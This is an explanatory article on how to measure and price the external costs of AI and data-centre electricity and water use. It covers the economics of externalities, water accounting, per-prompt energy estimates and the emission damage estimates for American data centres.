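# The external costs of AI's energy and water use: how to measure them, price them and tell them from objections to AI itself

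## What is an external cost, and where could a data centre cause one?

A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers on which companies store data, run software for users elsewhere, and train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The servers need electricity, and many data centres also need water for cooling. Using either can cause harm. For example, a power plant that supplies the electricity may emit smoke, or a well near the site may run low. Economists call such harm an external cost, or negative externality, when it falls on people who have no part in the business and whom nobody compensates.

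Eric Masanet's *Estimating data center water use* (2026) reports that more than 50,000 English-language news stories mentioned data centres and water use in the first half of 2026, compared with about 24,000 in all of 2025. In the resulting debate, "cost" can mean a litre of water, the damage from taking that litre, a higher electricity bill, or a feeling that AI is not worth having at all. The economics of external costs offers a way to distinguish these meanings.

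### A factory, a fishery and five dollars

Suppose the owner of a riverside factory can make one more unit of a product. The unit is worth $10 to a buyer and costs $7 to make, and the waste from making it does $5 of damage to a fishery downstream. The owner and buyer together gain $3, but the fishery loses $5, so making the unit leaves society $2 worse off. The owner and buyer will still go ahead, because neither bears the fishery's loss.

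That $5 is an external cost, which is a harm that an activity does to people outside the transaction and that the price does not include. It is also the marginal damage, or the harm that one more unit does, which can differ a good deal from the average damage. A full river may dilute a barrel of waste until it is harmless, while the same barrel kills the fish in a drought.

The factory may still be worth running despite the damage. If the buyer valued the unit at $13, owner and buyer would gain $6 between them, and society would come out $1 ahead after counting the damage. A harm is external only when whoever causes it does not face its cost. If the owner already had to pay the fishery $5 a unit, production would still kill fish, but the owner would face the whole cost of the decision and would choose not to make the $10 unit. In *Externalities, the Coase Theorem and Market Remedies*, David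 Autor (2004) writes that an externality arises when someone does not face the "correct price" of an action, which is its marginal social cost.

### Pigou's charge and Coase's reply

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou described a person who sells a service to a buyer and incidentally does "disservices" to others, who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and made townspeople spend more on laundry and lamps. Another was a landowner's game preserve, from which rabbits stray onto a neighbour's fields. Pigou made an exception where the neighbour is the landowner's tenant, because a lower rent then makes up for the rabbits.

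His remedy was for the state to tax activities that do uncharged harm and subsidise those that bring unpaid benefits. The tax should equal the harm to others, as Thomas Helbling explains in *What Are Externalities?* (2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund. A $5 charge raises the factory owner's cost to $12. The owner then stops making the $10 unit but still makes the $13 one, and no official has to judge which units are worth making. The charge has this effect even if none of the money goes to compensate the fishery.

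Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists who reason this way consider the harm to only one side. Stopping the factory spares the fishery but harms the factory's owners. The harm is reciprocal, so someone has to decide which party may harm the other.

Coase illustrated the point with cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops, where a third steer destroys a further $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third means turning down $3. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3 above his other costs. The law therefore affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

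The same reasoning applies to the factory. The fishery would pay up to $5 to prevent a unit that is worth $3 to the owner and buyer, and any payment between those amounts leaves everyone better off. Bargaining can also lead to a cheaper solution. If the fishery could avoid the damage by moving its nets for $1, the best outcome would be to make the $10 unit and move the nets, for a net gain of $2. A flat $5 charge on the factory would prevent that gain. In Coase's own example, a farmer earns $2 from a field where the cattle do $3 of damage, and both men gain if the cattle-raiser pays the farmer to leave the field unplanted.

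This assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. With smoke, which may affect a vast number of people, he accepted that government regulation could do better than the market, though he also thought regulation commonly costs more than the harm. Helbling adds that property rights must be clear and that neither side can know much more than the other. The atmosphere doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody owns it and everybody uses it.

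Neither economist has a complete answer for data centres. An operator and a farmer who pump from the same aquifer could negotiate a deal if the law is clear about how much water each may take. The people who breathe the smoke from a distant power plant are too many and too scattered to negotiate one, and those who will live with a warmer climate in 2100 cannot take part in negotiations at all.

### Why a higher price is a different kind of harm

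A newcomer to a town offers $1,100 a month for a flat that rents for $1,000, so the sitting tenant has to match the offer or move out. If the tenant stays and pays, the extra rent is not an external cost, even though the tenant is worse off and had no part in the newcomer's decision, because the landlord receives exactly the $100 that the tenant loses. If the newcomer had instead burned tyres in the yard and spoiled $100 worth of clean air, nobody would have received anything in return.

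Economists call the tenant's loss a price effect, or pecuniary externality, which is a loss or gain that reaches others only through a changed market price. Eric Rasmusen's student handout *Notes on Externalities* (1998) illustrates this with an auction. Smith bids $500 for a chair, and Jones, who had bid $450, must now offer $501 to get it. This may hurt Jones as much as a blow to the face, but the seller gains what Jones loses. Pigou had used the same argument against people who wanted railway companies to compensate canal owners. The canals' customers gained what the owners lost through lower prices.

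The two kinds of loss call for different responses. Charging the tyre-burner prevents damage, but charging the newcomer does not, and it may keep the flat with someone who values it less. If the tenant is poor and the landlord rich, fairness may be a good reason to help the tenant, but the rent increase is not evidence that society is wasting anything.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, show that the cancelling-out holds for small price changes in competitive markets where prices reflect true costs. It can fail where there are monopolies, distorting taxes or uncorrected pollution. It can also fail where information is poor or some markets do not exist, which they say describes practically every real economy. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*,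 give a numerical example of a missing insurance market. Producers in it cannot insure against bad outcomes, and everyone would be better off if they all chose differently from how the market leads them to choose. The textbook distinction is therefore best treated as a presumption. Anyone who claims that a price rise wastes resources, rather than just moving money, should be able to name the market failure responsible and give some idea of its size.

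### How a data centre gets rid of its heat

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building continuously or the equipment fails. In a common cooling system design, the heat passes through three loops of fluid.

In the server loop, cool air or liquid flows through the racks, absorbs their heat and passes it to a loop of chilled water. A chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, keeps that water cold by moving its heat to an outdoor loop, which often ends in a cooling tower. There, warm water falls as spray through a rising stream of outside air. Some of it evaporates, removing roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat per litre, and the rest goes back cooler to absorb more.

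Water evaporating from a cooling tower leaves its minerals behind. To stop them from building up, operators regularly drain some of the concentrated water, called blowdown, and top the tower up with fresh "makeup" water. If a tower takes in 100 litres, evaporates 75 and drains 25, the drained water carries the minerals from all 100 litres, at four times the original concentration.

An operator can avoid evaporation by installing a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air over pipes of warm fluid. This usually takes more electricity, because a chiller needs more power to move heat into hot air than into evaporating water. This energy-water trade-off may be weakening. Some new AI servers can run on cooling liquid as warm as 45 °C, and Masanet calculates that a dry cooler could then cool them without a chiller whenever the outside air is at 40 °C or below, which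 is most of the time in most climates.

The phrase "closed loop" causes a lot of confusion. It means that the same fluid keeps circulating, but a building can have a closed loop at the servers and an evaporating tower on the roof. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) makes a similar point about "liquid cooled", which describes how heat leaves the servers but not how it leaves the building. Filling the closed loops takes little water, so the amount a data centre uses for cooling depends mainly on whether, and how often, it evaporates water outdoors. By Masanet's estimate, the chilled-water loop of a large data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment needs between 0.5 and 1.5 million litres, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

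The amount of water and power a data centre uses for cooling changes with the weather. On cool days, many operators can switch the chillers off and cool the building with outside air. On hot afternoons, the same building may draw far more water or power than its yearly average. Its peak demand, the most it draws at one time, determines how much capacity the local water system and the grid must have ready.

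### Counting the water

*Water use terminology*, from the US Geological Survey, a federal science agency, gives the standard American definitions. A withdrawal is water taken from the ground or diverted from a river or lake. Consumption is the part that evaporates, goes into a product or crop, or otherwise becomes unavailable for immediate use. The tower above consumes 75 of its 100 litres. If the town's pipes leak 10 litres on the way to the tower, the withdrawal is 110 litres.

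Withdrawal and consumption can differ greatly. Some power plants use once-through cooling, in which river water passes through the plant and returns warmer. For common types of power plant other than hydropower, Masanet cites withdrawals from zero to more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour, while consumption stays below 5. Hydropower figures can be much higher because water evaporates from the reservoir, and they depend heavily on how analysts account for that evaporation. One American source gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if the analyst attributes all the evaporation to electricity, and about 4 if the analyst subtracts what evaporated before the dam existed and divides the rest equally among the reservoir's uses.

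The USGS does not count water as "consumed" if it returns to a different river basin, even though people in the first basin have lost it.

Direct water use takes place at the data centre, and indirect water use takes place at the power plants that supply its electricity. The Pacific Institute (2026), an American water research group, also counts the water used to make microchips and other equipment as indirect, whereas Masanet calls it "embodied" and keeps it separate. Totals from different authors may therefore include different uses of water.

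A data centre's cooling system affects where water is consumed as well as how much. Alston and colleagues modelled new data centres in Michigan together with the power plants that would raise their output to serve them. Air cooling nearly halved total water consumption compared with evaporative cooling, but it used more electricity, which raised indirect water consumption at the power plants by about a third. A report covering only the data centre's site would leave out this increase, some of which occurred in river basins with no data centre.

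The computing researcher Jonathan Koomey told Molly Taft of WIRED in 2025 that he was increasingly inclined to leave indirect water out of a data centre's total, because people seldom count it for other industries. That is a fair objection to comparing a data centre's direct and indirect water use with only the water from a golf course's sprinklers. The objection is weaker for external costs, because a river that runs low below a power plant harms the same people whichever industry's total includes the water.

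### Where the harm could fall

| Where | What happens | Who could bear an unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants that burn coal, gas or oil | Carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere | People everywhere, including later generations |
| The same plants, and any generators at the data centre | Fine particles and other pollutants enter the air | People downwind |
| Power plants with water cooling | Water evaporates, or returns warm to the river | Other water users, fisheries, wildlife |
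| The data centre's water source | Withdrawals lower a river, reservoir or aquifer | Well owners, farmers, households, wildlife |
| The data centre's drains | Blowdown carries concentrated minerals and treatment chemicals | Sewage works and people downstream |
| Factories that make chips and servers | Manufacturing uses power, water and chemicals | Neighbours of the factories |

The table lists places where a data centre might cause an external cost, but an entry does not establish that it does. A litre that evaporates beside a full reservoir may harm nobody, while a litre drawn from a shrinking aquifer may force a neighbour to drill a deeper well. Location does not matter in this way for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) also lists the cost of new pipes and treatment works, which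 can end up on household bills. Whether that is an external cost, a price effect or something else depends on how the utility sets its rates.

If a power company already paid a charge equal to the damage from its emissions, it would pass at least part of that charge on to the data centre through the price of electricity. Charging the data centre separately for the same emissions would count the harm twice.

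## How much electricity and water does AI use?

Any estimate of AI's external costs starts from a quantity of electricity or water, and published figures vary widely. Estimates of the water used to produce a single piece of chatbot text range from 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, to 519 millilitres, slightly more than a standard bottle. Part of this 2,000-fold gap is due to error, and part to researchers counting different things.

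### What a figure counts

A watt-hour (Wh) runs a 10-watt bulb for six minutes and is a convenient unit for one prompt, while a country's use is easier to give in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a trillion watt-hours. Companies usually describe a single facility by its capacity in megawatts, which is the most power it can draw, not what it uses. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full capacity all year would use 0.88 TWh. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres use only about half of the grid capacity they request, so such a data centre probably uses closer to 0.44 TWh.

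The best-known figures for a single prompt are the ones Google published in August 2025. The median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The average can be much higher than the median if a few prompts use far more than the rest. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one long task uses 100 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh but the average is 1.24 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then miss four-fifths of the electricity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave an average of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT, but Ritchie points out in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that he gave no method with it.

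Google's figures cover the AI chips, the computers that host them, idle backup machines and the building's cooling. They leave out training, which means building a model before anyone can use it. To include training, an analyst has to spread its electricity use over the prompts that follow. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours (thousandths of a TWh) and a year of ChatGPT prompts at 383. Spreading a 60-gigawatt-hour training run over that year adds about 16% to the electricity counted for each prompt. But companies also use computing power for experiments and abandoned runs. Smith and colleagues use an industry estimate that training of all kinds took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024, which would add roughly half to the electricity counted for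 each prompt. They expect the share to fall to about 20% by 2030.

Google's water figure also covers only water used at the data centre, which works out at about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. Generating a kilowatt-hour in the United States takes very roughly another 3 to 6 litres, based on Aczel and colleagues' numbers. Including that would raise Google's figure from 0.26 millilitres to between 1 and 2. Google also leaves out the water used to make the chips.

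### National and global totals

The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is about 950 TWh. The share is much higher where data centres cluster. According to Ritchie, they use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

Two detailed estimates of US data centers' electricity use in 2025 differ in whether they include cryptocurrency mining. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, includes it and arrives at 251 TWh, of which mining is about a fifth. Smith and colleagues, who exclude it, give 192 TWh for 2024 and growth of 22% the year after, which makes about 234 TWh for 2025. Without mining, Muller's figure is about 200 TWh, so the two totals are close partly by chance.

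The methods differ too. Muller takes the power capacity of some 2,800 facilities and assumes that they use 55% of it on average. In a sensitivity test at 75%, the total would be about 340 TWh. Smith and colleagues estimate how many servers companies have bought and still run, multiply by the power each draws, and add storage, networking and cooling. Their estimate is weakest for the custom AI chips that Google, Amazon and Meta design for themselves. For lack of better data, they assume that all these chips are in the United States, which pushes the total up.

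Other American totals for 2025 are higher. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reports a figure of 256 TWh from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank. McCarthy, at the news site Canary Media, reports a figure of nearly 313 TWh from the Energy Institute. The institute puts the American share of the world total at almost 40%, which implies a world total near 800 TWh, so it and the IEA must be counting different sites or making very different assumptions. For the United States, 200 to 250 TWh without mining is a reasonable working range.

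### AI's share

Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, such as hosting websites, streaming films and running banks' software. Muller attributes 15% of American data-centre electricity, or 38 TWh, to AI, a share he takes from a 2025 review. Aczel and colleagues use a share of just over 20%, or 93 TWh, for the world in 2025.

Newer data suggest that AI's share of data-centre electricity is higher. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, against 17% growth for all data centres. From the agency's data, Ritchie puts their 2025 consumption at 155 TWh, about a third of the total for data centres worldwide. For the United States, Ritchie puts all data centres at about 5% of national electricity and AI-focused ones at "probably" around 2%, which makes AI's share about 40%. Between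 a third and 40% of Smith and colleagues' total is roughly 80 to 95 TWh, more than twice Muller's figure. Damage estimates based on the 15% share are therefore likely to be too low.

An "AI-focused data centre" is a building full of specialised chips, so this measure misses AI that runs in ordinary data centres and includes any other work that the AI-focused ones do. Nobody outside the companies can say how far these two errors cancel out. It is clearer that AI's electricity use is growing. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of American data-centre electricity by 2030, not counting the power needed to cool them.

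### From a short prompt to a long agent task

For years, the standard figure for a chatbot query was 3 Wh, ten times the figure for a web search. *From myth to metrics*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, traces it to a February 2023 Reuters interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. It is unclear whether he meant electricity or money. A researcher then took 0.3 Wh, the figure for a search in a 2009 Google blog post, and multiplied it by ten. Goldman Sachs and the Washington Post repeated the tenfold comparison in 2024.

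Estimates for a short text prompt have since converged on about a tenth of that. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft Research study, gives a median of 0.31 Wh for the largest models, with the middle half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. It also finds that prominent public estimates overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times because they assume conditions unlike those in a busy commercial service. Google reported a 33-fold fall in electricity per prompt over the twelve months to May 2025, so a figure can be badly out of date within a year.

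Falling figures for short prompts are of little use for estimating the electricity and water that newer uses consume. A reasoning model writes out lengthy intermediate reasoning before it answers, and an agent plans a task and carries it out in several steps, using other software.

| Task | Electricity | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Data centre, without training |
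| Text reply from a large open model | 0.31 Wh | AI chips only (IEA) |
| Typical image | 2.9 Wh | Published benchmarks (Aczel and colleagues) |
| Reasoning, or a simple agent task | About 1 to 8 Wh | AI chips only (IEA) |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 Wh | AI chips only (IEA) |
| Long, high-resolution video clip | More than 400 Wh | Published benchmarks (Aczel and colleagues) |

Chips account for 50% to 60% of the electricity used in a large data centre, so Ritchie doubles the agent figure to 100 Wh, about 400 times what the median Gemini prompt uses. Someone who gives an agent 24 such tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, about as much as one tumble dryer load and 7% of the average American's daily electricity use. A hundred ordinary chatbot questions would use 0.03 kWh.

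The 50 Wh figure is a rough estimate. The IEA derived it from benchmarks of an open model and assumed that the agent calls the model four to six times. Commercial services probably run their models more efficiently, but an agent that works for hours makes far more than six calls, and it can keep going without anyone waiting for an answer.

Short prompts can't account for AI's total electricity use. The IEA considers a case in which people send 10 billion queries a day, four times ChatGPT's reported traffic in mid-2025, and each uses a generous 1 Wh. That would come to about 3.6 TWh a year, which Ritchie notes is only about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. This gap doesn't cast doubt on the total, because the IEA estimates it from server shipments, not counts of prompts.

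Training takes some of the other 98%, though the largest training runs that companies have reported each used less than 1 TWh. Ritchie's best guess is that the electricity goes to AI that people use without asking for it, in search results, social media feeds, advertising and translation, and to growing use by businesses. Idle machines may also use some of it. Smith and colleagues assume that servers that answer prompts will be busy only 20% of the time even in 2030, because companies must have enough of them for the busiest hour, and that an idle server draws 20% of its maximum power. On those assumptions, idling accounts for at least 44% of these servers' electricity.

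### Does an email use a bottle of water?

In September 2024, the Washington Post, working with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, reported that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water and 0.14 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

Dividing the water by the electricity gives 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for an American data centre if one counts the water used by power plants as well as cooling towers. The problem is the 140 Wh, which is more than 400 times Altman's average for a ChatGPT query and more than the IEA's chips-only figure for an agent task with reasoning. At 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, the email would take about 1.1 millilitres of water using the Microsoft study's median of 0.31 Wh, or 2.2 millilitres using 0.60 Wh. A bottle would cover roughly 230 to 450 emails.

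The claim dates from 2024, when models were less efficient, so it should be compared with figures from that time. If Google's electricity per prompt fell 33-fold to reach 0.24 Wh, the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. At 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, that is 29 millilitres of water, so one bottle would cover 18 prompts. In 2023, the same Riverside group published an estimate of one bottle for every 10 to 50 replies from the older GPT-3, which is much closer to this result than a bottle per email is.

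Water use is somewhat uncertain even for a plain email. In a July 2025 life-cycle analysis of one of its models, the French company Mistral put it at 45 millilitres for a reply of about a page. Unlike Google's figure, this includes the manufacture of servers. At that rate, a half-litre bottle covers about 11 replies, though each is longer than a 100-word email. The amount also depends on the model, the length of the text, the number of drafts and the source of the electricity.

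A bottle is a plausible amount for some requests, however. If someone asked an agent to search a year of correspondence, check several calendars and then write the email, and the task used 100 Wh, it would use 370 millilitres of water at 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, or nearly three-quarters of a bottle.

### The widest boundary: the United Nations University report

Aczel and colleagues estimate that generating electricity for the world's data centres in 2025 took 4.5 trillion litres of water, of which AI accounted for more than 900 billion. They compare the total with the minimum annual household needs of over 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa, at 20 litres per person per day. It is also about as much as 25 million American homes use indoors in a year, based on the household figures in Masanet's paper.

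Their totals for ChatGPT alone work out at about 4.2 millilitres of water per prompt, 16 times Google's figure of 0.26. They assume 0.42 Wh of electricity per prompt, compared with Google's 0.24, which explains a factor of less than two. The remaining factor of nine comes from the water used per kilowatt-hour, which is about 10 litres in their calculation and 1.1 in Google's.

Those 10 litres are a global average over every way of generating electricity, including hydropower and burning crops and wood. Electricity from crops and wood takes over 30 times as much water per kilowatt-hour as electricity from coal. Hydropower's contribution to the average can change about twentyfold depending on how reservoir evaporation is counted, as in Masanet's American example.

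A global average also fits data centres poorly. Nearly half of them are in the United States, where, by Aczel and colleagues' own figures, electricity takes roughly half as much water as the average or less. Most of a reservoir's evaporation would also happen without data centres. The calculation is a legitimate inventory of the water consumed in generating the world's electricity, but it probably greatly overstates how much more water people lose to power generation because of AI. Despite its very wide boundary, it also omits the water that evaporates at the data centres themselves.

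Figures like these can also change when they are repeated. Aczel and colleagues write that running models, as opposed to training them, accounts for 80% to 90% of AI's energy use. Chua (2026), in the Physics World article *AI data centres' electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report*, reports this as "day-to-day search queries" accounting for 80% to 90% of data centres' energy costs. The original figure covers every use of AI, from video to fraud detection, and excludes data centres' other work.

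### What companies disclose

Kneese and Strubell (2025), in *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts*, describe voluntary reporting as the norm in the United States. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon publish annual sustainability reports, but their contents vary. The IEA had to estimate the electricity use of Amazon's data centres from the company's water figures. When Kneese and Strubell wrote in June 2025, OpenAI published no such report.

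The law requires some disclosure, but seldom of the figures needed to work out how much electricity and water AI uses. California's SB 253 requires large companies that operate in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions, but not their water use or the share of their emissions due to AI. A 2024 EU regulation goes further, requiring data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity and water use every year, although the EU publishes only aggregate figures. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption for regulators, but not for the public.

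The IEA complains that no company that has published a per-prompt figure has also said how it divides its computing between training, chat, video, agents and everything else. Smith and colleagues also found almost no verifiable data on how busy the servers that answer prompts are in ordinary operation. When they raise their assumption about how busy these servers will be in 2030 from 20% to 30%, and idle power from 20% to 30% of the maximum, their forecast of electricity use by American data centres rises by 133 TWh, more than half of what those data centres used in 2025.

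## What damage do the emissions do, in money?

Pricing the harm from a data centre's electricity requires working out which power plants ran, what they emitted, whom the emissions reached and what the damage is worth. Muller has done this for about 2,800 American data centres and estimates the damage from their 2025 electricity use at $24.6 billion. Greenhouse gases account for about 80% of that, and other air pollution for the rest.

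### From a kilowatt-hour in Virginia to a sum of money

Virginia's data centres use more electricity than any other state's, so they make a good worked example. Muller's capacity-based method from the previous section gives 46.4 TWh for 2025.

Every power plant in a grid region feeds the same wires, so nobody can tell which one supplied a particular server. Muller therefore divides the total emissions from the region's plants by all the electricity they generated, including nuclear and wind power, and applies that average to every data centre in the region. His figures for Virginia imply an average of about 0.39 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

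The harm from other pollutants, unlike the harm from carbon dioxide, depends on who lives downwind. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air to form PM2.5, fine particles 2.5 micrometres across or less, which the wind can carry for hundreds of kilometres. Muller uses a computer model called AP4 to estimate how much these emissions raise PM2.5 concentrations in each county. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimate that a chip factory in Chandler, Arizona, does $26 million to $39 million of health damage a year, counting the electricity it uses. They estimate that the same factory in Licking County, Ohio, would do $94 million to $156 million of damage a year, and that most of the increase would come from the power plants that supply it.

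The next step turns concentrations into deaths:

deaths = population × yearly death rate × (1 − e^(−β × rise in PM2.5))

The rise is in micrograms per cubic metre. The number β measures how steeply mortality rises with pollution, and it comes from studies that followed large groups of adults for years. Suppose mortality rises by 6% for every 10 micrograms, which makes β about 0.0058, and that 10,000 people die in a county in an ordinary year. If data centres raise the concentration there by 0.01 micrograms, they cause about 0.6 extra deaths a year, which doctors could not tell apart from the others.

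Muller counts only deaths. Earlier research found that deaths make up the vast majority of air pollution's cost. Adding illness could also count the same harm twice, for example when a patient goes to hospital with asthma and later dies of it.

Muller values each death at $10 million, the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had preferred. This "value of a statistical life" is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not to save a known person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate what people would pay from the extra wages in dangerous jobs or from surveys. Muller follows the usual practice of applying the same value at every age and income, so the death of someone with a year to live counts as much as the death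 of a child.

Finally, he multiplies the tonnes of carbon dioxide by the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage that one more tonne does. His main figure is about $190 a tonne.

| Virginia's data centres, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 46.4 TWh |
| Carbon dioxide (implied) | about 18 million tonnes |
| Climate damage at $190 a tonne | $3.42 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution (implied) | about 87 |
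| Damage at $10 million per death | $0.87 billion |
| Total damage | $4.29 billion |
| Damage per megawatt-hour | $92 |
| Average commercial price per megawatt-hour | $95 |

On these assumptions, a Virginia data centre that pays the average commercial price covers about half the total cost of its electricity, including the damage from emissions. In six of the ten states with the largest damage, the damage per megawatt-hour is higher than the price. Most of those 87 deaths may occur outside Virginia, and nearly all the climate damage falls elsewhere.

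Muller calls his totals "gross" because he does not subtract what power companies already pay for emission permits. Where they do pay, part of the damage is no longer external.

### How firm is the national total?

Greenhouse gases account for $20.0 billion of the $24.6 billion, and other air pollution accounts for $4.6 billion, equivalent to about 460 deaths valued at $10 million each. Data centres in Virginia and Texas cause 30% of the total, and those in ten states cause 70%. Among those ten states, the damage per megawatt-hour ranges from $66 in Oregon to $152 in Iowa, so the same server can do more than twice as much harm in Iowa as in Oregon.

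Muller gives a range of roughly $10 billion to $33 billion, which he gets by changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Total damage |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | $24.6 billion |
| Carbon at about $50 a tonne | $9.9 billion |
| Steeper rise in deaths with pollution | $30.7 billion |
| Data centres run at 75% of capacity instead of 55% | $33.6 billion |

Combining the steeper mortality response with data centres running at 75% of capacity would bring the total to about $42 billion. But the 75% assumption is hard to believe, because it implies 343 TWh of electricity. Smith and colleagues' count of servers, plus Muller's figure for cryptocurrency mining, gives about 285 TWh for 2025. The carbon value and the mortality response are more serious sources of doubt.

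Mining also accounts for $5.2 billion of the main estimate, which leaves about $19.5 billion for all other data centres. Muller attributes 15% of the total to AI, or $3.7 billion, which he considers small beside AI's likely contribution to economic output. As the previous section explained, 15% is probably too low. If AI used 80 to 95 TWh, the damage at Muller's national average of $98 per megawatt-hour would be $8 billion to $9 billion. With carbon at $50 a tonne, it would be $3 billion to $4 billion.

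The total may soon be much larger. Data centres that companies were planning in the third quarter of 2025 would use another 210 TWh and do $20.8 billion of damage a year, a third of it from sites in Virginia. That assumes companies build all of them and that the power plants stay as dirty as they are now.

Muller also finds that the damage nationally is about 5% of the value that the data-processing industry adds to the economy. In North Dakota, the damage is more than five times the industry's output, while California has 37% of the industry's national output and only 2% of the damage. The places with the servers can therefore be far from the places with the income. Because much of the value of the work done in North Dakota's data centres shows up in other states' accounts, the state's ratio is little help in judging whether they are worth running.

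### What does a tonne of carbon dioxide cost?

The social cost of carbon affects Muller's total more than any other choice. His main estimate implies about 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which do $20.0 billion of damage at $190 a tonne and $5.3 billion at $50. In Virginia, using the lower value cuts the estimated damage from $92 to about $38 per megawatt-hour. Nationally, it raises air pollution's share of the damage from a fifth to nearly half.

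Both values come from the Biden administration, the lower one from 2021 and the higher one from 2023. To estimate them, analysts model the climate and the economy with and without an extra tonne, and add up the difference in damage over the next few centuries. They discount later damage because a dollar today can grow by the time the damage occurs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $52 today, compared with $138 at 2%. The 2021 figure uses the 3% rate, while the 2023 figure uses 2% and also draws on newer research into the effects of warming.

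More research could narrow the disagreement about damage from warming, but it can't fully settle the discount rate, which depends partly on how much weight the present generation should give to later ones. Someone who rejects the $190 figure therefore needs a reason to prefer another value. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lower one, since the true damage could also be higher.

### Average and marginal emission rates

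An external cost depends on the marginal damage, and the plants that supply one more megawatt-hour may be very different from the regional average. Muller uses average rates, assuming that data centres are part of the ordinary load that a region's plants serve around the clock.

A hypothetical region gets 50 TWh from nuclear plants and 50 TWh from gas plants, which emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so its average rate is 0.2 tonnes. A new data centre needs 10 TWh. The nuclear plants are already at full capacity, so the gas plants supply all of it and emit another 4 million tonnes. This raises the region's average rate to about 0.22 tonnes, and an analyst who used that rate would attribute only about 2.2 million tonnes to the data centre. If the region had coal plants instead of nuclear ones and gas still supplied the extra power, the average rate would overstate the data centre's emissions,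 because it would include coal that would have been burned anyway.

The one advantage of average rates is that the emissions assigned to each customer add up to the region's total, whereas with marginal rates the sum can be far higher or lower. Average rates are therefore a reasonable way to divide responsibility for existing pollution. Marginal rates are the right ones for deciding whether to build a data centre or what to charge it.

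Muller's state figures imply average emission rates of about 0.31 tonnes per megawatt-hour in Oregon and 0.58 in Iowa. If efficient gas plants, which emit about 0.4 tonnes, supplied the extra electricity in both states, climate damage per megawatt-hour would be roughly $76 in each. That is up from $58 in Oregon and down from $111 in Iowa, so most of the difference between the two states would disappear.

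The national total is less sensitive to which plants supply the power. If gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour supplied all 251 TWh, the climate damage would be $19 billion, close to Muller's $20 billion. If coal plants emitting about 1 tonne per megawatt-hour supplied a quarter and gas plants the rest, it would be $26 billion. This is a real possibility, since Han and colleagues report that growing demand from data centres is already delaying the closure of some coal plants. But a data centre that leads to new wind or solar farms could cause far less damage than the average.

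There is weak evidence that average rates understate health damage. Han and colleagues use marginal rates to estimate that one technology company's 13 American sites have a health cost of $393 million a year, or 52% of the sites' electricity costs. Their national estimate for power plants, which uses average rates, is only 41% of data centres' electricity costs, even though it counts illness as well as deaths. Some of the gap may be due to where the company's sites are, since they are not a random sample.

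### Health costs of $20 billion a year

The abstract of Han and colleagues' paper puts the health costs of American data centres at more than $20 billion a year by 2028. That figure excludes climate damage, so the comparable part of Muller's $24.6 billion estimate is the $4.6 billion for air pollution. Han and colleagues' figure is more than four times as large.

About half of the gap comes from the difference in electricity use. The $20 billion estimate is for a high-growth scenario in which data centres use 580 TWh in 2028, 2.3 times Muller's figure for 2025. For 2023, when data centres used 176 TWh, Han and colleagues estimate $6.7 billion in damage and 433 deaths. Their low-growth scenario for 2028 gives $11.7 billion.

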